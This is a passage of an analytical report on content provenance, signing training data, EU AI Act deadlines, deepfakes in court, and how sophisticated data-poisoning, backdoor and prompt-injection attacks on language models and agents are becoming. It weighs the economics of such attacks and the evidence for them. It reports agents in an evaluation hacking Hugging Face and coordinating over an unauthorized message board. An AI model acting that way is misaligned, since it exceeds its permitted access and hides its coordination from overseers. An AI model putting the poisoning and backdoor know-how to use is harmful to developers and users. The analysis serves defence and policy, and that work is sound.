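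Devices can also fail. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in late August 2025. A user, Adam Horshack, soon found that he could get the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken, and Nikon suspended the service on September 5, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack later got a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) notes that the suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, so cameras that already had one could keep signing.

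Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. That was probably the right decision, but it left photographers who had used the feature honestly without proof that their images were authentic. The cryptography had worked, but the camera's software had signed something it shouldn't have.

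### How much media carries a record

Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Three years later, hardly any news photos reach readers with a C2PA manifest. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) checked 7,350 images from 477 news sites in 122 countries on November 1, 2026, and found manifests in 0.54% of them, or about 40 images.

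Even that figure makes the system look better than it is. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes an earlier crawl that found 15 manifests in 6,845 images. OpenAI had signed six of them, presumably to mark AI-generated pictures, and four were on IPTC's own site. Adobe and Canva, which make design software, had signed the other five. No camera maker had signed any of the 15, although an edited picture's history could still include a camera's manifest. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network recompresses a picture.

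Broadcasters that control their own players have done better. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news every day since September 2025, according to IPTC.

As long as so few genuine pictures are signed, a missing signature means almost nothing. Suppose that a share a of genuine pictures carries credentials and that no forgery does. The absence of credentials then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by

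1 / (1 − a)

If 0.54% of genuine pictures have credentials and no fakes do, a missing record multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1.005, so a viewer learns nothing useful from it. The factor would rise to 10 if 90% of genuine pictures had credentials, and a missing record would then be a good reason for suspicion.

Reaching 90% would take more than new cameras, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends adding an invisible watermark, which holds less information but can survive long enough to lead a viewer to a full record stored elsewhere. The watermark creates a new risk, because an attacker may be able to make a forged picture match someone else's genuine record.

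Social media companies have promised to use such marks to label AI-generated posts. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labeled only 169 of them (33%). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test in March 2026 with over 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images.

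Many of these failures occur without any attempt at forgery. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube recognized everything made with OpenAI's tools. But Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to the output of its own generator. Meta used a different kind of metadata, which several other platforms missed. A forger can avoid a label by choosing a generator that adds no marks.

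In an experiment with 6,114 people, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* found that labels made news images seem more credible and increased trust in the source. This helps honest publishers, but a label would also have made a fake image such as Horshack's pug more convincing.

### Signing a dataset

The same tools can protect training data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organizations to hash their datasets, sign the original version and have whoever changes the data sign each revision. They also recommend a signed ledger of changes that people can add to but not edit. A common way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

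Hᵢ = hash(entry i, Hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 10, H₁₀ and every later hash change. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies say to abort the run and audit the whole database.

For the warfarin records, this would stop an intruder who changed doses in the stored file. It wouldn't stop the dishonest contributor in the experiment by Müller and colleagues, who would sign the false records like any others. The signature would help only after someone discovered the fraud, when the researchers could use it to find and remove everything the contributor had supplied. They would still have to refit the formula.

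For datasets that consist of web links, the guidance recommends a hash for each item, which several maintainers adopted after Carlini and colleagues' warning. But a web crawl has no trusted original to compare with. A developer can hash the pages after downloading them, which guards against later tampering but doesn't remove any poison already in them. NSA and its partners advise organizations that can't check such data properly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Taken literally, this advice would rule out pretraining on the open web for most small developers. The agencies admit that filtering out malicious data at this scale is a "best-effort endeavor".

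Some of the advice now looks doubtful. The guidance suggests that when there are only a few poisoned examples, adding clean data can outnumber them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that adding clean text did not consistently change the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a system's performance as a sign of an attack and slow ones as ordinary drift, but a backdoor that leaves accuracy on normal inputs unchanged would cause neither.

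### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties. Article 10 covers data governance for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. Their developers must track how they collected the data and where it came from, look for biases and gaps, and use data that is representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples.

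Article 50 applies more widely, requiring companies that provide generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with exceptions for law enforcement and lighter rules for art and satire.

Most of the dates for high-risk systems have moved. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before many of these duties were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for Articles 10 and 15. For Article 50, the law firm Cobalt gives the original date of August 2, while VdA, another firm, reports that the marking duty was postponed to December 2. The later date applies only to generators that were already on the market.

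| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 10 and 15(5), stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15(5), AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 50, marking by new generators | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 50, marking by generators already on the market | December 2, 2026 |
| Article 50, disclosure of deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |

The developer of a system that reads CT scans for tumors therefore has until August 2028 to meet the Act's requirement on poisoning, although EU medical-device law already sets general safety rules. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so these two articles don't cover most of the language models in the earlier experiments.

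The marking duty also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. It isn't obvious how this applies to a partial deepfake, because replacing one word changes very little of a recording but can reverse what the speaker said. A criminal who runs an open model at home will ignore the duty, so it will mainly label content from people who weren't trying to hide anything.

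### Calling a real recording fake

Deepfakes also help people caught on genuine recordings, who can now claim the recordings are fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing true stories as misinformation. Participants learned of a scandal involving a politician, who in some versions made such a denial. The denial could work by making people unsure what was true or by rallying supporters against an opponent who was supposedly spreading lies.

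Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician, including among supporters of the other party, and helped more than apologizing or staying silent. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and in one experiment a fact-check eliminated the benefit. The denials did not lower people's general trust in the media.

The reassuring result for video may not last. Schiff and colleagues had posted their findings by 2023, when convincing fake video was much rarer. Viewers who know that anyone can now make one have more reason to believe a denial.

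### What courts ask for

In US federal courts, a party that offers a recording as evidence normally needs only enough proof for a jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is, under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Testimony from a witness who recognizes the voice can be enough, even though a cloned voice might fool that witness.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, has drafted Rule 901(c), a stricter procedure for suspected deepfakes. Suppose a plaintiff offers a phone video of a car crash and the defendant calls it fake. The defendant would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated with generative AI. If the defendant did so, the plaintiff would have to convince the judge that the video was more likely than not authentic, and testimony from a witness who recognized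 the scene would ordinarily no longer be enough.

The first step spares the court and the plaintiff the time and expense of answering an unsupported accusation. The draft doesn't directly address the liar's dividend, which the committee describes as the risk that jurors will stop trusting any evidence. The committee leaves that risk to an existing rule against confusing evidence and to judges' power to control what lawyers argue. The draft also doesn't specify how much weight a deepfake detector's result should carry. Detectors often misjudge unfamiliar material, so they could wrongly flag a real video as fake and cast doubt on it.

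The committee decided in May 2026 not to propose the rule for now, but to keep it ready. One reason was a survey in which only 15 of 931 judges said they had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The survey is a poor measure of how many fakes reach courts, since it leaves out those that nobody challenged. In October, the committee heard from technology companies. According to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*, an OpenAI policy adviser doubted that AI-generated images could be detected scientifically in the future. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by November officials were moving towards shelving the AI rules altogether.

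Ontario is going ahead with proposed civil rules that include a procedure for challenging AI-generated or altered evidence, according to The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The consultation draft required the party offering the evidence to show that its value as proof outweighed the risk of prejudice.

Courts have so far managed with existing rules. In one California case, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted an AI-generated video as genuine testimony, and the court caught it. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* warns that the court could do so only because the fake used outdated technology. Judges can also punish baseless claims that evidence is fake. In a 2021 case that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites, a federal court in New York overturned a judgment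 for the defendant because the defense lawyer had told the jury, without any evidence, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

Signed recordings could settle some of these disputes quickly, but Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, reports a concern that they would put people without signing devices at a disadvantage. If judges and juries come to expect a signature, a bystander who films a police shooting on an old phone may have a harder time proving that the video is real.

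## Why attacks are expected to become more sophisticated, and how strong the evidence is

Signing recordings and datasets takes money and effort, and how much signing is worthwhile depends partly on how skilled forgers and data poisoners become. Many forecasts predict "more sophisticated" attacks without defining what that means.

An attack is more sophisticated than an earlier one if it needs less access, changes less data, is harder to notice, has a longer-lasting effect or hits its target more precisely, and is no worse in the other respects. An observer can check all five. A larger number of attacks wouldn't by itself be a rise in sophistication.

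The table applies these measures to nine earlier cases. Only Tay and the Pravda network happened outside research.

| Case | Access needed | Data changed | How noticeable | How lasting | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, spam filter | Send email | 17% of messages | Obvious padding | Until the filter relearns | All mail |
| 2016, Tay | Post on Twitter | Unknown | Obvious within a day | Until Microsoft shut it down | Everyone |
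| 2018, warfarin formula | Add records | 20% of records | Fails a check against known doses | Until someone refits the formula | All patients |
| 2018, dog and fish photos | Add one image and have a copy of the network | 0.06% of images | Looks right, correct label | Fails if the developer retrains every layer | One photo |
| 2019, CT scans | Enter a hospital's network | 0.003% of a scan | Fooled radiologists in 99% of readings of added tumors | As long as the file | One patient |
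| 2022 onward, Pravda | Publish websites | About 0.002% of archived web pages | False claims in plain view | While chatbots can find the pages | Broad topics |
| 2023, expired domains | Buy a domain | 0.01% of pictures | Picture doesn't match its caption | As long as the downloaded copy | One concept |
| 2025, 250 documents | Get text into pretraining | 0.00016% of tokens | Random tokens | Unproven after post-training | Prompts with the trigger |
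| 2026, agent backdoor | Get text into pretraining | 0.1% of tokens | Reads like technical writing | Survives clean post-training | One company |

The poisoned share of training data fell about 100,000-fold between 2004 and 2025, but mostly because datasets grew. The number of poisoned items differed much less, with 481 messages in the spam experiment compared with 250 documents.

The agent backdoor lasts longer and has a more precise target than the 2025 gibberish attack, but the experiment used about half a million documents instead of 250.

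The clearest advance is that attackers need less access than before. In 2017 the attacker was a dishonest supplier who controlled the whole training set, whereas anyone can buy a web domain or post a comment. Users may even be able to poison post-training data. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors, describes how they could coax a chatbot into biased answers and then give those answers a "thumbs up", which would shift the model if its developer trains on the ratings. According to *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), poisoning 1% to 5% of the data on people's preferences can noticeably change a model's answers. For a developer using 100,000 ratings, that would be 1,000 to 5,000 ratings.

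### What the official forecasts predict

In its May 2025 report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make intrusions more frequent and intense, mainly by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors".

The forecast covers break-ins to computer systems. It excludes influence operations, which would include many political deepfakes, and doesn't name training-data poisoning. It does list supply-chain attacks among the threats to AI systems, and tampering with a dataset could count as one. It also warns that weak encryption lets attackers intercept and manipulate data, which is how researchers altered the scans of a medical dummy on a hospital's network.

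Tampering means interfering with an AI system's development to plant backdoors or hidden objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that the practical feasibility of tampering "has not been established". Some researchers expect it to become more dangerous because more capable models could carry out more sophisticated planted behavior, while others expect security measures to be enough.

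In an Israeli memorandum of April 2026, Hershkovitz is much more confident, calling poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and arguing that it is often easier to start than a conventional cyber operation. Hershkovitz advises governments to assume that some poisoning will happen, which is a sensible precaution. But the four cases in the memorandum's summary include no subtle attack by a real adversary. Tay and the Pravda network were crude, while the warfarin study and the work on Wikipedia and web image collections were research.

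The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program on backdoors, calls web-scale poisoning "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". It relies on the same research by Carlini and colleagues as Hershkovitz does. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a threat survey, also relies on that research and cites the 250-document experiment as well. These assessments are not independent, so counting them separately overstates the evidence.

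The newest official forecast is the NCSC's annual review, published on November 3, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, the NCSC considers it highly likely that a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware will hit UK critical infrastructure by 2028. Its head, Richard Horne, expected an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

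After studying AI-run intrusions, Google's security researchers expect "increased stealth and sophistication", as TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports. Their forecast is about intrusions, and it matters for data integrity mainly because someone who breaks into a hospital archive or a developer's storage can change the data there directly.

### How the NCSC's forecast has fared

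The NCSC also judged in May 2025 that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, and that skilled people would still have to take part. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%.

The forecast of more sophisticated attacks still looked right in autumn 2025. That September, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but people made four to six critical decisions per target.

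Three events in 2026 went further:

- In July, the security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that a language model planned and carried out without human direction. When a login failed, the model found the fault and fixed it within 31 seconds, according to Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*.
- Also in July, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorized.
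- In November, Google reported a criminal system that studies security updates, works out which flaws they fix, and attacks computers that haven't installed them, all without human involvement.

Whether these events refute the forecast depends on what counts as "advanced". The attack Sysdig described relied on known, unpatched flaws and a factory-default password. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports Google's findings that such tools can identify relatively simple flaws and that they currently sacrifice stealth for speed. The Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss as simple. No criminal ordered it, but the NCSC's forecast was about whether such attacks would be developed, so a demonstrated ability should count.

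The forecast was therefore too cautious about automation. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% scores

(1 − 0.3)² = 0.49

if the event happens, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Lower is better. This is a poor score, but a single result can't discredit a forecaster, since about three in ten events with a probability of 30% should happen. The NCSC had also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

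The rest of the forecast has been largely accurate. The attacks of 2026 mostly used familiar methods, as the NCSC's earlier assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), had also predicted. That assessment considered the more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025, which also seems to have been right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used evidence from before December 2025, when nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. Such an attack was reported months later. The report's doubts about tampering could become outdated just as quickly, although nothing comparable has happened with tampering yet.

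### Writing the poison is already cheap

A language model can vary the wording of thousands of false documents, as one did for the agent-backdoor experiment, so filters that remove repeated text won't catch them.

Writing the poisoned text costs very little. TechRadar reports that criminals resell stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 420,000 tokens in the 2025 experiment's 250 documents would cost between $0.04 and $10.50, and the 100 million tokens for the agent backdoor would cost between $10 and $2,500. If AI prices keep falling, the savings won't matter much to anyone who can afford the rest of the attack.

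Getting the documents into the training data is much harder. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an automated system that tried to post a comment on ten random web pages per second would need a little over five hours to place 250 documents, but almost 15 months to place half a million. Moderators and spam filters would make both slower.

AI may also help attackers post poisoned content on sites that require an account, which Graf and colleagues' simple commenting attack couldn't reach. Google found a contractor building a platform to manage more than 100,000 online accounts, with virtual phones and automated agents running thousands of fake personas. TechRadar's report doesn't connect the platform with data poisoning, but attackers could use a similar one for that purpose.

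Falling costs could matter more for testing attacks in advance. To find out whether a backdoor will survive post-training, an attacker has to train a model and test it. The agent researchers did this with models of up to 4 billion parameters, which is beyond most criminals' means. If training gets cheaper, more attackers will be able to find out what works before they publish anything. They would still have to guess at leading companies' private filters and training methods.

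Cheap AI is a good reason to expect more poisoned data, and more varied kinds of it, but it is weaker evidence that attackers will plant lasting, precisely targeted backdoors.

### Agents offer a bigger prize and an easier target

Because a poisoned agent can run harmful commands, poisoning has become more rewarding, and so more likely to attract people with money and skill.

However, agents also read web pages, emails and files while they work, and changing one of those is usually much easier than poisoning a future model's training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites PoisonedRAG, an attack on retrieval that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five false documents per question. Prompt injection also remains hard to stop. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that attackers succeed about 50% of the time when they get ten tries.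 If the tries were independent, a single try would succeed less than 7% of the time.

Some real attackers have already taken an easier route than poisoning training data. TechRadar reports that suspected hackers edited the configuration files of Claude Code, an AI programming tool, at cryptocurrency firms on two continents. The edits changed what an agent reads when it starts work.

Attackers are therefore likely to respond to agents first by tampering more with the material agents read. Poisoning training data is more useful when an attacker wants the effect to continue after someone deletes a tampered page, or to reach people whose agents would never visit it.

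Hershkovitz also warns of poison that stays dormant until a crisis. This is possible in principle, but developers replace their models often. The attacker's documents would have to get through the filters again each time, unless the developer reused the old data or built the new model from the old one, which an attacker preparing for a war that may come in ten years can't count on.

### Better deepfakes and the Arup fraud

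The evidence of improvement is strongest for deepfakes. Editing a medical scan, for example, now takes only a typed instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Another study found that deepfake detectors did about 50% worse on fakes from real life than on standard test sets. Even with warning labels, people recognized only 21.6% of AI-generated videos, up from 10.7% without them.

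Better tools don't necessarily lead to subtler attacks, because a fraudster has little reason to make a small edit to a real recording if people can't tell that a wholly synthetic person is fake.

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million ($25 million) and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

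The police said the criminals had made the fakes from existing public recordings, which required no access to Arup's systems. The attack targeted one employee, who discovered the fraud as soon as he contacted head office. An equally simple check beforehand would have prevented it.

One spectacular case is little evidence of how common such frauds are, and official figures don't establish it either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces monthly counts from a database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. In these counts, reported incidents involving AI-generated content have increased greatly since 2021, but they include deepfake pornography as well as fraud. Reports can also increase because journalists pay more attention, and embarrassed victims may never come forward. The safety report concludes that reliable statistics on frequency and severity are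 lacking.

Business email compromise, an older kind of fraud, caused about $2.8 billion in losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, which is more than 100 times what Arup lost. In this fraud, criminals impersonate a manager or supplier, or take over their account, to redirect a payment. The category doesn't separate out deepfakes, so some of these cases may involve them, but the fraud worked long before deepfakes existed.

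### Attackers use what works

Nearly all the progress in the table of cases comes from researchers. They have good reason to improve on earlier attacks, because a crude, well-known one isn't worth publishing. Criminals and propagandists want a result, so they can use an old method if it still works.

Attackers often succeed without sophisticated methods. Among large organizations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, which summarizes the NCSC's 2026 review. Attackers exploited software exposed to the internet, sent deceptive messages, misused valid accounts or exploited remote-access services. The Pravda network gets false claims into chatbots' answers by copying articles, without any hidden trigger.

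A simple calculation helps to explain who would bother with something better. If an attack succeeds with probability p, brings in V when it does and costs c, the attacker can expect to gain

pV − c

Suppose a crude attack costs $100 and works 5% of the time, while a subtle one costs $20,000 and works 50% of the time. For a single attempt on a single target, the subtle attack is better when

0.50V − 20,000 > 0.05V − 100

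which means that V must be more than about $44,000. But an attacker with many possible targets could spend the same $20,000 on 200 crude attacks and expect ten successes instead of half of one.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. A subtle attack makes sense when the attacker needs to hit a particular target, when failure would expose the attacker or when the victim must never find out. All three conditions apply to a state that wants to corrupt a rival's intelligence software, but none to an ordinary fraudster. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC also expected only highly capable states to get the most out of AI in advanced operations.

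States could do a lot of damage with a few such attacks, so the problem would matter even if the attacks were rare. But if they were rare, a trend would be hard to see in statistics about ordinary crime.

### Better filters may leave subtler poison

Developers' filters are improving, which should reduce the amount of poison in training data, but they don't remove every kind equally well. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite poisoned pages, false claims were almost ten times as likely to survive as triggers. The poisoned documents that remain would therefore be harder to notice on average, even if attackers had not become more skillful.

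Attackers can also adapt to filtering. Once a filter catches random characters, they have to write sentences that look normal to get past it. We can therefore expect filtering to reduce the number of successful attacks, but not to make attacks simpler.

AI helps defenders too. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the UK AI Security Institute and the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes Project DROMOS, which uses advanced AI to look for flaws in government software. Its pilot found hundreds of potential flaws.

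That success may not carry over to poisoned data. A defender can often confirm a software flaw by running the program and watching it fail, but has no such test for a sentence about which command to run, because true, mistaken and malicious sentences can look the same. AI could still help by comparing claims with trusted sources, where those exist.

The benefits of AI for cyber defense will also be unequal. In 2025 the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to it by 2027. A large AI company can use its own models to screen its training data, but a hospital adapting a small open model may have nobody to screen its data.

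### What the lack of confirmed cases proves

There are few documented cases of deliberate poisoning outside research, and the clearest, such as Tay, were easy to see. Reports of cyber attacks are a poor guide to poisoning. The NCSC received 1,831 in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant, but someone who publishes a false web page hasn't broken into anything, and the developer who copies it into training data may never know there was anything to report.

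The lack of cases is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. If n attacks have taken place and each has an independent chance d of coming to light, the chance that nobody has noticed any of them is

(1 − d)ⁿ

For crude poison that makes a model visibly worse, the chance of detecting each attack, d, might be 50%. The chance of missing all of 20 such attacks would then be about one in a million, so they are probably rare. For a backdoor that appears only on one company's computers, d might be 5%. The chance of missing all 20 would then be 36%, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that such backdoors are rare.

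Nobody knows the value of d for a large AI company. A company could estimate it by having an outside team plant harmless triggers in its training data without telling the people who filter the data or test the model, then counting how many triggers those people find.
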